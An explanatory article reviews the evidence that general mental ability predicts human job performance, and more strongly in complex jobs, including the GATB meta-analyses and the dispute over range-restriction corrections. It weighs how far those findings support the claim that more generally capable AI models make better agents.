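# Human general intelligence and complex job performance as an analogy for AI agents

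## What is the argument from human workers to AI agents?

Personnel psychology studies how employers choose and assess workers, including whether mental tests can predict job performance. Thousands of studies have examined one predictor, general mental ability (GMA), which is whatever a broad set of cognitive tests measures in common. People with higher GMA scores tend to perform better at work, and most of the older studies find a stronger link in complex jobs than in simple ones. AI systems now carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, and the argument extends this finding to them. If ability matters most in demanding human jobs, perhaps more generally capable AI models will make better agents.

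In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Among people, GMA predicts job performance, and predicts it more strongly in complex jobs.
2. It does so because complex work demands general reasoning and learning.
3. Agentic tasks resemble complex, autonomous work.
4. AI models differ along a general capability factor, which plays the part among models that GMA plays among people.

Therefore success at agentic tasks should rise with general capability.

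An agentic task is one in which an AI system takes many steps with tools towards a goal, with little human direction. Job autonomy is how far workers decide for themselves what to do, when and how. It differs from job complexity, since a night watchman may have plenty of autonomy in a very simple job. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions when it works as an agent. This poses some difficulty for premise 4, which ranks models alone, because an agent's success depends on the model and the harness together.

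The strength of the conclusion depends on how much of premise 1 applies to AI agents. If only the first half does, we should expect some positive link between general capability and agentic success. If the second half does too, the link should be stronger on hard tasks than on easy ones. That prediction is more interesting, but also more likely to be wrong.

### Who makes the argument?

Nobody seems to have published all four premises together, so the argument is a reconstruction from separate sources. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, states the first two premises for people: those with higher GMA learn job knowledge faster and judge better in unfamiliar situations, and the link between GMA and performance strengthens as jobs get more complex.

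In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models, like the one found in human testing. One benefit they saw was that researchers could then study what such a factor predicts. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, comes closer to the argument from human workers to AI agents. He notes that general intelligence strongly predicts human job performance, then extracts a general factor from AI benchmark scores. But he studies how the correlations among benchmarks change over time, and he does not extend the argument to agents at work.

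In a related argument, Freddie deBoer speculates in *g reliant skills seem most susceptible to automation* that the jobs that rely most on general intelligence are the most likely to be automated. The reconstructed argument is about which models will do the work well, and either claim could be true without the other.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing workers and agents directly in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They point out that employers can assume every adult applicant shares basic cognitive abilities, so they look for what sets candidates apart. The researchers think this works reasonably well for people but fails for AI systems, whose strengths and weaknesses don't follow a human pattern. They propose describing each system by a profile of 18 capabilities, rather than a single score, and matching that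 profile to a job's requirements.

An older debate on the forum LessWrong concerns premise 4. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended treating intelligence as fairly unified, in machines as well as in people. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, written when GPT-4 was current, replied that human abilities are correlated largely because humans have roughly the same architecture: nearly everyone has vision, long-term memory, language and basic motor control. It argued that AI systems need not share an architecture, and that whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter is a bad question. One reader agreed that AI systems had no general intelligence factor, but made a large exception for raw computation, which he suspected would turn out to be their equivalent.

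### General mental ability and g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. In his data, marks in classics and French correlated at .83, and marks in mathematics and music at .51. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) Psychologists have since found that scores on different cognitive tests almost always correlate positively, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

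The letter g stands for the statistical factor that summarises these correlations. To compute it, a researcher first puts every test on a common scale, then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In symbols, person *i*'s score on the factor is

*g*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ᵢₖ

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the person's standardised score on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test. According to Krakauer, a single component of this kind typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test scores. Tests that require more mental manipulation tend to correlate more closely with g. Repeating a string of digits backwards is a better indicator than repeating it forwards, for instance, which fits well with premise 2.

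Employers usually estimate g by adding up scores on a few tests, without using factor weights. The total is called a GMA composite. For the Wechsler intelligence scales, the total and the factor score correlate above .95, so using the total instead makes little difference.

The composite score behind much of the evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service developed to match people to jobs. According to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019), the battery's 12 tests give scores for nine aptitudes, including physical ones such as finger dexterity. The score for general learning ability, G, is the sum of scores on three tests (vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space), converted to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Someone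 with a G of 120 is one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84% of people if scores follow a bell curve.

The choice of composite is somewhat arbitrary. The psychologist John Hunter, whose analyses of the battery in the 1980s became the standard reference, built a different one by adding the verbal and numerical aptitudes to G. This added a computation test, but it also counted vocabulary and arithmetic reasoning twice, for which Salgado and Moscoso see no technical justification. Such choices are fairly harmless because of the positive manifold. The verbal and numerical aptitudes share no test and still correlate at .67, so two reasonable composites will rank people in much the same order.

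Researchers disagree about what g is. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a regularity in test scores that hardly anyone denies, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that causes the regularity. Accepting psychometric g doesn't require accepting psychological g. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, proposed that the mind consists of many small independent units and that each test draws on a sample of them. Any two broad tests would then share some units, so their scores would correlate even if there were no general ability.

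The dispute hardly matters to an employer, because a score can predict performance whatever the score reflects, but it matters a good deal for the argument about AI. Premise 1 needs only psychometric g. Premise 2 is a causal claim, and the argument relies on it to justify moving from people to a very different kind of system. If Thomson was right, a GMA score predicts performance in complex jobs because the tests and the jobs draw on many of the same units. We would then want to know whether AI benchmarks and agentic tasks overlap in a similar way, and we cannot learn that from human data.

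The word "general" also has a second meaning in discussions of AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats generality as breadth, on a scale that ends with a system able to do every human cognitive task. Premise 4 uses the word in the psychometric sense, where it describes correlations across a population. Models that could do only mathematics and coding would lack breadth, but they would show a strong general factor if the models that were better at one were also better at the other. No factor could be found from a single model, even one that could do everything, because there would be no other models to compare it with.

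### What it means to predict performance

To learn whether a test predicts performance, a researcher also needs a measure of how well each worker does the job, which psychologists call the criterion. Salgado and Moscoso found three criteria for job performance in the GATB studies: supervisors' ratings, production records and work sample tests, in which people do part of the job under test conditions. They also found grades and instructors' ratings, which measure success in training.

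Supervisors' ratings agree only modestly with more objective measures of job performance. Salgado and Moscoso also suggest that general mental ability (GMA) may predict workers' best performance, as in a work sample, better than their typical performance. A benchmark for AI agents is much more like a work sample than a year of work under a supervisor, so it matters which measure a finding about human workers used.

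The validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and job performance. If it is .30, between the average of .22 in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* and the older estimate of .51, its square is .09. Differences in test scores then account for 9% of the variance in performance (the average squared distance from the mean). The other 91% is associated with other factors, including experience, motivation, luck and rating errors.

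A correlation of .30 explains only nine per cent of the variance in job performance, but it can still be useful. Workers who score one standard deviation above the mean on the test perform, on average, .30 of a standard deviation above the mean on the job. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half of test scores has about a 60% chance of being in the upper half for performance, against 40% for someone in the lower half. *Why g Matters* (Gottfredson, 1997) argues that the most important interpretations for social policy are individuals' odds of success and changes in groups' average performance. A company choosing between two AI models probably also wants to know the odds.

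Some researchers have started to ask for validity coefficients in AI. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) gives the example of someone who picks a language model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. The choice makes sense only if reasoning scores correlate strongly with skill at tax forms, which someone has to check. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), found that researchers had rarely done this kind of check for ability tests.

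Single studies of workers are too small to measure reliably how well a test predicts job performance. Hunter's GATB data covered 38,620 people in 515 studies, or about 75 people per study. In samples that small, if the true correlation is .30, chance alone will spread the results from about .1 to about .5. Two employers could use the same test for the same kind of job, and one might conclude that it is nearly useless and the other that it is excellent.

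A meta-analysis deals with this by combining many studies. According to Hunter (1986), averaging the correlations removes the sampling error, and the analyst then corrects the average for measurement error and range restriction, both of which lower it. Range restriction means that the workers studied have a narrower spread of test scores than the population of interest. The averaging is uncontroversial, but the corrections have caused most of the disagreement over how large the effect is.

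A meta-analysis can also test for moderators, which are variables that change the strength of a relationship. Job complexity is a moderator if the validity coefficient differs between simple and complex jobs. The second half of premise 1 is that the coefficient rises with complexity, a pattern known as the complexity gradient. This is different from the tendency of people with higher GMA to end up in higher-level occupations. Schmidt and Hunter's review *General mental ability in the world of work* presents evidence that GMA predicts both the level people reach and how well they perform once they are there, but only performance within a job bears on the argument.

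### How researchers code job complexity

Most of this research defines complexity rather narrowly, using codes from the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991), a catalogue of American jobs which the O\*NET database has since replaced. Three digits in each job's code give the most complex thing the worker does with data, people and things, in that order. Lower numbers mean more complex functions, so 0 on the Data scale is "synthesizing" and 6 is "comparing".

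The dictionary's front matter, *1991DOT Foreword* (1991), takes a printing-machine job as its example, with the code 652.382. The first three digits identify the occupational group. The 3 means that the worker compiles information, the 8 that he or she takes instructions from others, and the 2 that the job involves operating and controlling a machine. Salgado and Moscoso, who follow Hunter's scheme, sort jobs into three levels from the Data and Things digits:

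| Complexity | Codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Data 0 or 1, or Things 0 | Machine setter, who plans the operations and prepares machines for other workers |
| Medium | Data 2, 3 or 4 | Printing-machine operator |
| Low | Data 5 or 6, or Things 6 | Machine feeder, who puts material into automatic machines and takes it out |

Office jobs get their complexity level from the Data digit of their job code. The code 187.167, in the professional, technical and managerial group, has a Data digit of 1, for "coordinating", so it counts as high complexity. When two people coded the same studies for complexity, their codes correlated at .90, so the coding is at least consistent.

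The scale is still crude. It omits the People digit, so negotiating or mentoring adds nothing to a job's complexity unless it is also reflected in the Data digit. The codes also don't record how long a piece of work takes or how many steps it has. The US Department of Labor addresses autonomy only in its definitions of some functions on the Things scale, which mention a worker's latitude for judgment.

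This makes premise 3 less obvious than it sounds. Suppose an AI agent spends hours moving figures from thousands of invoices into a database. The task is agentic because it takes many steps with tools and little human direction. But the dictionary classifies this kind of work as "copying" (transcribing, entering or posting data), which has code 5, or low complexity. An agent that investigates why the invoices and the bank records don't match is at least "analyzing", which is medium, and may be "synthesizing", which is high. So agentic tasks can fall at any of the three levels, and the human evidence on complex jobs applies most directly to those near the top.

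## Does general mental ability predict performance better in complex jobs?

In the older American studies, general mental ability (GMA) does predict performance better in more complex jobs, but the clearest difference is between simple jobs and all the others. There is much less evidence that GMA predicts better in highly complex jobs than in moderately complex ones. This weakens the argument about AI agents, which relies mostly on highly complex jobs.

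Most of the evidence comes from the GATB studies that the US Employment Service ran over about forty years. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, used 515 of them, 425 on job performance and 90 on training. John Hunter had examined six ways of classifying jobs and concluded that complexity was the key dimension in all of them. With his job families merged into three levels, the operational validities were .56 for complex jobs, .50 for medium ones and .39 for simple ones. An operational validity is a validity coefficient corrected for error in the performance measure and, where justified, for range restriction. It is not corrected for error in the test, because employers have to use the scores people actually get.

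Frank Schmidt and colleagues (2008) later applied a newer range restriction formula to Hunter's estimates, which raised them by about a fifth, according to Salgado and Moscoso. Salgado and Moscoso went back to the original technical reports, which gave them about 100 more samples and 6,000 more people than Hunter had. Their estimates are lower than Hunter's, partly because supervisors' ratings turned out to be more reliable than he had assumed, so there was less error to correct.

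Some evidence comes from outside the GATB. Hunter and Hunter also reanalysed averages that the psychologist Edwin Ghiselli compiled from thousands of earlier studies, and Salgado and colleagues (2003) meta-analysed European studies.

| Analysis | Data and design | Validity for job performance, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Hunter; Hunter | 515 GATB studies, 38,620 people; Hunter's own GMA composite | High .56, medium .50, low .39 |
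| Schmidt and colleagues | Hunter's estimates with a new correction for range restriction | High .68, medium .62, low .50 |
| Salgado and Moscoso | 630 samples from 467 GATB reports, 1950–1985; the battery's own composite, G | High .50, medium .44, low .32 |
| Hunter and Hunter, on Ghiselli's data | Thousands of studies from the first 60 years of the twentieth century; nine occupational groups | From .61 (salespeople) to .27 (sales clerks) |
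| Salgado and colleagues | European studies; the same three levels of complexity | Higher in more complex jobs |

The three GATB analyses share most of their data, so they amount to one finding. Their estimates of how well GMA predicts performance overall differ, but the gap between complex and simple jobs is .17 or .18 in each.

Ghiselli's data support the gradient only roughly. Hunter and Hunter list the nine groups in order of cognitive complexity, with managers at the top, and say that validity falls with complexity. Vehicle operators, toward the bottom of the list, have a validity of .28, but managers have .53, slightly below clerks (.54) and well below salespeople (.61). From these figures alone, we might conclude that GMA matters less in simple jobs, but not that it matters most in the most complex ones.

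The European evidence is more useful because it comes from different workers and mostly different tests. Salgado and colleagues coded complexity the same way Hunter did, and Salgado and Moscoso list the result among the earlier findings they replicated, though this judgment is not fully independent because Salgado is an author of both papers. Bertua and colleagues (2005) did a separate meta-analysis for Britain. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, a review, reports corrected validities of .50 to .60 for British and German workers, which supports the general level of Hunter's estimates but doesn't show whether validity rises with job complexity. The European evidence therefore adds some confidence about the direction of the effect but little about its size.

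Job complexity affects which abilities predict performance best much more than it affects how predictable performance is. The GATB's scores for psychomotor abilities, such as coordination and dexterity, predict performance better in simple jobs than in complex ones. Hunter estimated validities of .23 for GMA and .48 for psychomotor ability in jobs that involve feeding machines and taking material away from them, and of .58 and .21 in jobs that involve synthesising information. When Hunter and Hunter combined the two kinds of ability, the correlation with performance varied only from .49 to .59 across all the job families.

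### Supervisors' ratings, work samples and production records

The average for each level of complexity combines several measures of performance, which Salgado and Moscoso also analysed separately. The table gives the operational validities of G for each measure, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Criterion | High complexity | Medium complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample tests | No studies | .55 (9) | .40 (2) |
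| Supervisors' ratings | .50 (45) | .44 (214) | .34 (178) |
| Production records | No studies | .37 (7) | .20 (24) |
| Instructors' ratings in training | .60 (2) | .53 (35) | .55 (8) |
| Grades in training | .62 (38) | .64 (33) | No studies |

(Correcting for error in the test as well gives true-score correlations, which estimate the link between ability itself and performance. For medium complexity these are slightly higher: .57 for work samples, .46 for supervisors' ratings and .39 for production records.)

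General mental ability predicts all three measures of job performance better in medium-complexity jobs than in simple ones. The evidence is strong only for supervisors' ratings, which supply 437 of the 479 samples. The two work sample studies in simple jobs covered 137 people in total, and the 95% confidence interval for their true-score correlation runs from .08 to .75. For production records, the size of the difference depends on the choice of composite. With G, the validities are .37 in medium jobs and .20 in simple ones, but with Hunter's composite they are .28 and .22, which is a very small difference.

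Even for supervisors' ratings, most of the increase in the correlation is between simple and medium jobs. The confidence intervals for the true-score correlations are .31 to .38 in simple jobs, .43 to .49 in medium ones and .45 to .59 in complex ones. The first two don't overlap, but the last two overlap considerably. Before any corrections, the average correlations with ratings are .20 in simple jobs, .27 in medium ones and .28 in complex ones. Nearly all of the difference between medium and complex jobs therefore appears only after the corrections, which are larger for complex jobs because their workers' test scores vary less.

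Validity differs between performance measures at least as much as it does between levels of job complexity. In medium-complexity jobs, validity is .18 higher for work samples than for production records, while validity for ratings rises by .16 from simple to complex jobs. Random error in the production records can't easily explain the .18 gap. One week of output is a poor guide to a worker's usual output, with a reliability of only .55 in jobs without piece-rate pay, but reliability over 30 weeks is .97. Salgado and Moscoso also corrected for this kind of error. They point instead to the difference between workers' best and typical performance.

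In other data, GMA predicts work samples better than ratings by an even wider margin. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, recalculated averages from a set of studies that Hunter had collected outside the GATB. GMA had a validity of .49 for hands-on performance tests and .27 for supervisors' ratings, corrected only for error in the criterion. They also cite Project A, a large US Army study in which GMA had a validity of .63 for soldiers' core technical proficiency but only .15 for a factor that reflected ratings by supervisors and peers. The .63 is somewhat inflated because the proficiency score included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another.

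Researchers disagree about which measure deserves more trust. Cucina and Hayes think ratings are often poor measures of job performance, because supervisors don't see everything their staff do and are open to social influences. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* is also sceptical of simple ratings, but treats their flaws as a weakness in the case for GMA, since nearly all of the research uses such ratings. Both could be right, because bad ratings might hide a strong link between GMA and performance, or create the appearance of one if supervisors give higher marks to people who merely seem clever.

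For the analogy with AI agents, the missing studies are a bigger problem than the quality of the ratings. Agent benchmarks resemble work samples, so the most useful human finding would be the validity of GMA for work samples in highly complex jobs, but there are no GATB studies of this. The validity of .55 comes from jobs of medium complexity, and we can't infer a higher figure for complex jobs without assuming the gradient we are trying to establish. Hunter writes that industrial psychologists had pleaded with each other for more than 50 years to use objective work samples, but that few had the resources, and realistic tests of complex work are presumably the most expensive kind.

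Another limit of the database is that all its performance measures concern how well people did their assigned tasks. According to Salgado and Moscoso, the results can't be extended to how helpful people are to colleagues, or to counterproductive behaviour such as theft. Someone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a company's systems would also want to know about the agent's equivalent of counterproductive behaviour.

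### Success in training

There is much less evidence that GMA predicts better in complex jobs when the criterion is success in training. Hunter reported that its validity for training was uniformly high across levels of job complexity. Hunter and Hunter put this validity at about .55 across job families. They also cite three large studies in which researchers tried most known methods of classifying jobs and found no families where GMA's validity for training differed significantly.

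Salgado and Moscoso conclude that complexity is a relevant moderator, but most or all of the rise in validity they report could come from differences in which measures were used at each level. When they pool instructors' ratings with grades, validity rises from .55 in simple jobs to .58 in medium ones and .62 in complex ones. All eight samples for simple jobs used instructors' ratings, while 38 of the 40 samples for complex jobs used grades, which GMA predicts somewhat better. For grades alone, validity is slightly lower in complex jobs than in medium ones. For instructors' ratings alone, the only sign of a gradient is the figure for complex jobs, which comes from two samples with 108 people in total.

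So the gradient shows up in job performance but, as far as anyone can tell, not in training. This somewhat weakens the idea that GMA matters more in complex jobs simply because there is more to learn. However, the way instructors measured success may hide real differences. The National Academies' *GATB Validities* (1989), from a committee that reviewed the battery for the US government, notes that training courses usually measure success with written tests. These resemble the GATB itself, which might raise the correlation at every level of complexity.

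### Does the gradient appear in newer studies?

The committee had access to 264 studies that Hunter had not used, mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s. They covered 38,521 people, almost exactly as many as his original set. This makes them the best available check on whether the gradient holds within the GATB. The table gives the average uncorrected correlation between GMA and job performance in each of Hunter's five job families, with the number of workers in brackets.

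| Job family | Complexity | Hunter's studies | Newer studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising or coordinating information | High | .30 (2,424) | .25 (630) |
| Setting up machines and precision work | High | .31 (1,142) | .15 (3,900) |
| Analysing, compiling or computing | Medium | .27 (12,705) | .21 (19,206) |
| Copying or comparing | Low | .20 (13,367) | .18 (10,862) |
| Feeding machines and taking material away | Low | .14 (1,155) | .19 (200) |

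In Hunter's studies, the averages for high, medium and low complexity jobs, weighted by the number of workers, are .30, .27 and .20. In the newer studies they are .16, .21 and .18. The averages no longer rise with complexity, and the most complex jobs have the lowest one.

The collapse comes mainly from the machine-setting and precision jobs, where the correlation fell by half. Without both groups of industrial jobs, and judging complexity only by what workers do with information, the newer figures are .25, .21 and .18. This gradient is shallower than the one in Hunter's data (.30, .27 and .20), and the top figure is uncertain because, with 630 workers, sampling error alone could easily have moved it by .07 in either direction. Since most AI agents work with information rather than machines, this comparison is probably more relevant to them, and it gives the argument some support.

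Validity fell in four of the five job families, and the National Academies committee could not explain why. The newer studies used similar measures of performance, and a change in the mix of jobs could not account for the fall because it appeared within job families. Range restriction was slightly milder in the newer studies, which should have raised the correlations. The newer studies also included more black workers, for whom validities were lower on average, but the committee judged this to be a minor factor at best. The committee also considered whether pooling workers from many employers had blurred the ratings, since an average worker at one company might count as a good one at another. Computing separate correlations for each employer gave essentially the same results.

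Salgado and Moscoso cite the same committee for the claim that the validity of GMA doesn't decline over time. The claim has some basis, because the committee found no trend in validity for the two largest job families among studies with written reports. But it had no written reports for the 264 newer studies, where validity fell most. Salgado and Moscoso used only written reports, so their analysis probably omits most of those studies. Their gradient is therefore good evidence that Hunter analysed his data soundly, but much weaker evidence that the pattern lasted.

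### What counted as complex work

About 10% of Hunter's 515 studies date from the 1940s, 40% from the 1950s, 40% from the 1960s and 10% from the 1970s. The average sample across his studies and the newer ones had 11.4 years of education, slightly less than a full American high school education. Cucina and Hayes reviewed the jobs in the GATB studies and concluded that most were entry-level. Only 4% of the studies covered jobs that required a college or advanced degree.

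This changes what "high complexity" means. In Hunter's studies of job performance, about a third of the workers at that level were in machine-setting and precision jobs. These jobs require skill and planning, but they are not what most people now mean by complex work. Highly complex jobs of any kind were also rare in the research. Of the 35,113 people for whom Salgado and Moscoso had job performance data, 3,003 were in such jobs. The studies are most informative about jobs of medium complexity, which is reasonable for an employment service, since by one estimate that level covers 62% of American jobs.

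Software engineers and research scientists would probably be in the top level too, because the scale has no higher one. We can't tell from this research whether GMA predicts performance better among scientists than among machine setters. Validity might keep rising as work gets harder, or it might level off once a job is moderately demanding. The uncorrected correlations with ratings fit levelling off better, although range restriction may be hiding a further rise. Anyone who applies the gradient to an AI agent doing months of research is extrapolating well beyond the jobs in the data.

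Cucina and Hayes draw a more optimistic conclusion from the age of the studies. Manufacturing now employs far fewer Americans than in the 1970s, and more people do knowledge work. If jobs have become more complex and GMA predicts better in complex jobs, its average validity should have risen. Recent estimates are lower, which they call a paradox and treat as a reason to doubt those estimates. But if jobs have become more complex and validity really has not risen, an equally plausible explanation is that validity increases less with complexity than Hunter believed. The newer GATB studies also suggest this.

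## How large is the effect once the corrections are disputed?

When supervisors' ratings are the measure of performance, the validity of GMA is probably between .2 and .4. The best-known estimate, .51, comes from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998), which had more than 6,500 citations by 2023. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang et al., 2021) lowered the figure to .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke et al., 2023) then found .22 in studies from this century.

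Most of the drop from .51 to .31 comes from rejecting one statistical correction, and researchers still disagree about whether rejecting it was right. The complexity gradient appears with or without the correction, but it looks a good deal steeper with it.

### The two corrections

Rating error and range restriction both lower the raw correlation between test scores and ratings. Analysts correct for them one at a time, starting with rating error.

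To correct for rating error, the analyst divides the observed correlation *r* by the square root of the ratings' reliability *R*, which is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers:

*r*₁ = *r* / √*R*

The average observed correlation in Hunter's GATB studies was .25. With a reliability of .60, this becomes .25 / .775 = .32.

To correct for range restriction, the analyst needs *u*, the standard deviation of test scores among the workers divided by the standard deviation among applicants. If employers hired directly on the test, the formula is

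*r*₂ = *r*₁ / √(*u*² + (1 − *u*²)*r*₁²)

Hunter put *u* at .67, meaning that workers' scores were two-thirds as spread out as applicants' scores. The .32 then becomes .32 / .71 = .45. For medium-complexity jobs, Hunter started from .28 and got .36 after correcting for rating error. Correcting for range restriction then raised it to .51, the figure in the 1998 review.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about the correction for rating error. Sackett and his co-authors use a reliability of .60, but other analysts use .52, which would turn .25 into .35. The National Academies committee preferred a cautious .80, which gives .28. A minority of researchers object to using agreement between raters as a measure of reliability. Most of the argument, however, is about range restriction. Nobody disputes the formula, but its result depends heavily on *u*, which analysts often have to guess.

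### The case against correcting for range restriction

Researchers test selection methods in two ways. In a predictive study, applicants take the test and the researcher measures their job performance later. In a concurrent study, people who already have the job take the test. Only predictive studies include applicants' scores, which an analyst needs to calculate *u* directly. Meta-analysts usually averaged *u* over the few predictive studies that reported it, then applied the average to all their studies.

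Sackett and colleagues argue that this greatly overcorrects, because about 80% of the studies are concurrent and range restriction in those should be small. Employers chose the workers in a concurrent study on some other basis, such as an interview. This narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview results and test scores go together. The equations in the paper reduce to

*u* = √(1 − *ρ*²(1 − *v*²))

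where *ρ* is the correlation between the test and whatever the employer used, and *v* is how far hiring narrowed the spread on that other measure.

Suppose an employer hires the better half of its applicants. If it hires on the test, the spread of test scores among those hired is .60 of the spread among all applicants. If it hires on an interview that correlates .50 with the test, the spread only falls to .92. A correlation of .50 is generous, since it is about the highest that the researchers could find between ability tests and any other common selection method. For structured interviews, the correlation is nearer .30.

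Hunter's .67 is very hard to explain this way. To produce it, employers would have had to select applicants on something that correlated .80 with the GATB score and hire only the top 5%, or on something that correlated .90 and hire somewhat fewer than half. No employer in these studies hired on the GATB itself. About 80% of the studies tested current workers, and in the others the employment offices tested applicants but kept the scores from the employers.

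Hunter had no applicant data, so he pooled the workers from all the studies and used the spread of their scores instead. The National Academies committee was sceptical, because the pool resembles the national workforce more than the applicants for any one job. The 264 later GATB studies gave a *u* of .94, which implies hardly any restriction. But the committee found restriction only slightly milder in those studies than in Hunter's, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

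The European evidence has a similar problem. Salgado and colleagues' 2003 meta-analysis started from an observed correlation of .29, which rose to .40 after correction for rating error and then to .62 after correction for range restriction. The range restriction correction used a *u* of about .62, which came from only 20 of the 120 studies located, and 78% of all 120 were concurrent. In about half of the cases that supplied a *u*, the analysts had inferred it from the employer's hiring rate by assuming that the employer hired on the test alone.

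We can check that assumption against American college admissions, where test scores are available for both applicants and students. Across 174 colleges, the average offer rate was 62%. If admissions depended only on SAT scores, *u* would be about .65, but it was actually about .83. Colleges do use the SAT, so inferring *u* from hiring rates is presumably even less accurate when an employer doesn't use the test.

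Without a *u* they trusted, Sackett and his co-authors made no correction for range restriction in the GMA data. They call this the principle of conservative estimation, and SIOP, the field's professional society, puts it as "when in doubt, don't correct." They then averaged four sets of studies:

| Studies | People | Observed correlation | Corrected for rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATB, Hunter's set | 38,620 | .25 | .32 |
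| GATB, later set | Over 38,000 | .21 | .27 |
| Europe | 9,554 | .29 | .40 |
| Britain | 2,469 | .22 | .28 |

The average, weighted by sample size, is .31. About 86% of the people come from GATB studies, so .31 is largely a reanalysis of old data. It is also a slight underestimate if there was any range restriction. When the researchers assumed the most restriction they considered plausible, along with less reliable ratings, they got .36.

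### What the critics say

A critique by Oh, Le and Roth identifies conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies. In a 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accept that such conditions exist but find it implausible that the average study met them. The original hiring process would need to correlate above .70 with the test, and employers would need to hire 10% of applicants or fewer.

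Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, thinks the whole approach confuses the test with the ability. Employers want people who can reason, plan and learn, so they select on GMA whether or not they test for it. They ask for educational qualifications, which partly reflect GMA, and hold interviews, where brighter people tend to do better. People also move towards jobs that suit their ability. All of this narrows the spread of GMA among workers in any one job.

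He is probably right that a whole hiring process correlates more highly with GMA than any single part of it does. But correcting for this doesn't bring the estimate back to .51. If the correlation were .70 and employers hired the top 30%, *u* would be .80, and the .32 from Hunter's studies would become about .40.

Kulikowski also objects that comparing .51 with .31 is "comparing apples and oranges", because the .51 is for medium-complexity jobs and the .31 covers all jobs. The objection is fair, but about three-quarters of the drop comes from removing the range restriction correction, which lowers Hunter's .51 to .36. Including simple and complex jobs lowers it to .32, and adding the other three sets of studies lowers it to .31.

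Cucina and Hayes defend Hunter's use of the whole workforce as the comparison group. The GATB was a career guidance tool, and someone who had just lost a job might consider almost any other, so the "applicant pool" was the workforce. This seems right for a careers adviser, who wants to know how well people of very different ability would do in a job. An employer wants to know how to choose among the people who have applied. The argument about AI agents raises the adviser's question if we are comparing models of very different capability, and the employer's if a company is choosing among the best few.

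Even the adviser's figure is probably below .51. Sackett and Ostgaard (1994) found that scores vary only about 10% less among job applicants than in the workforce. If hiring then narrows the spread to .92 of the applicants' spread, as in the interview example, *u* is about .83 overall, and .32 becomes .38.

Cucina and Hayes also offer direct evidence from a 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs, where the average observed validity was .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent ones. If predictive studies had much more range restriction, their correlations should have been lower. This counts against the claim that the two designs differ greatly in range restriction, at least for clerical work. It doesn't show that restriction was severe in either, since the results would also be similar if both had very little. The designs also differ in other ways, such as how hard people try on the test.

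The critics don't entirely agree. Kulikowski's argument relies on people sorting themselves into jobs that match their ability. Cucina and Hayes think this unlikely, because people are bad at estimating their own GMA, and they concede that nobody has a solid explanation for Hunter's .67. Another reply, *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defends the corrections for concurrent studies on conceptual grounds and rejects the lower estimates. The dispute was still going in 2025, when several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which affirms the evidence for using the tests in hiring and admissions.

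Sackett and his co-authors seem to have the stronger argument about Hunter's correction. Their decision to make no correction at all is more debatable. A figure between .3 and .4 for the older studies would accommodate most of the critics' objections.

### Ratings or hands-on tests?

The critics' other main objection, which doesn't depend on range restriction, is that the estimates of .51, .31 and .22 are mostly or entirely about supervisors' ratings, and GMA predicts hands-on tests of job skill considerably better. Cucina and Hayes report validities from four branches of the US military of .44 for the general entrance test and .55 for combinations of cognitive tests chosen for particular jobs. These figures are corrected for range restriction, using a method that a separate National Academies review had endorsed.

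They also give results for reasoning tests with and without that correction. The table shows the results corrected only for error in the performance measure, so that Sackett's criticism doesn't apply to them.

| Type of reasoning test | Work simulations | Supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | .36 | .14 |
| Quantitative | .53 | .26 |
| Verbal | .42 | .19 |
| Based on formal logic | .51 | .22 |

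Each type of test predicts work simulations at least twice as well as it predicts ratings. Some of the difference may come from the format, because the simulations were fairly artificial and also covered knowledge of procedures. But format would need to have a large effect to fully explain gaps of this size.

Sackett and colleagues reply that hands-on tests measure maximum performance. A soldier who has to fix a broken radio while an observer ticks off the steps will probably try hard for as long as it takes. Ratings are supposed to cover months of ordinary work, which also depends on effort, so we should expect GMA to predict them less well. They think employers should choose whether to predict maximum or typical performance.

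Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests measure only what people can do at their best. Researchers often tell participants that the results are for research only, which gives them little reason to try especially hard. Personality also predicted soldiers' technical proficiency (.26) better than it predicted the factor that reflected supervisors' and peers' ratings (.18). If everyone were trying as hard as possible, we might expect personality to matter less on the technical measure.

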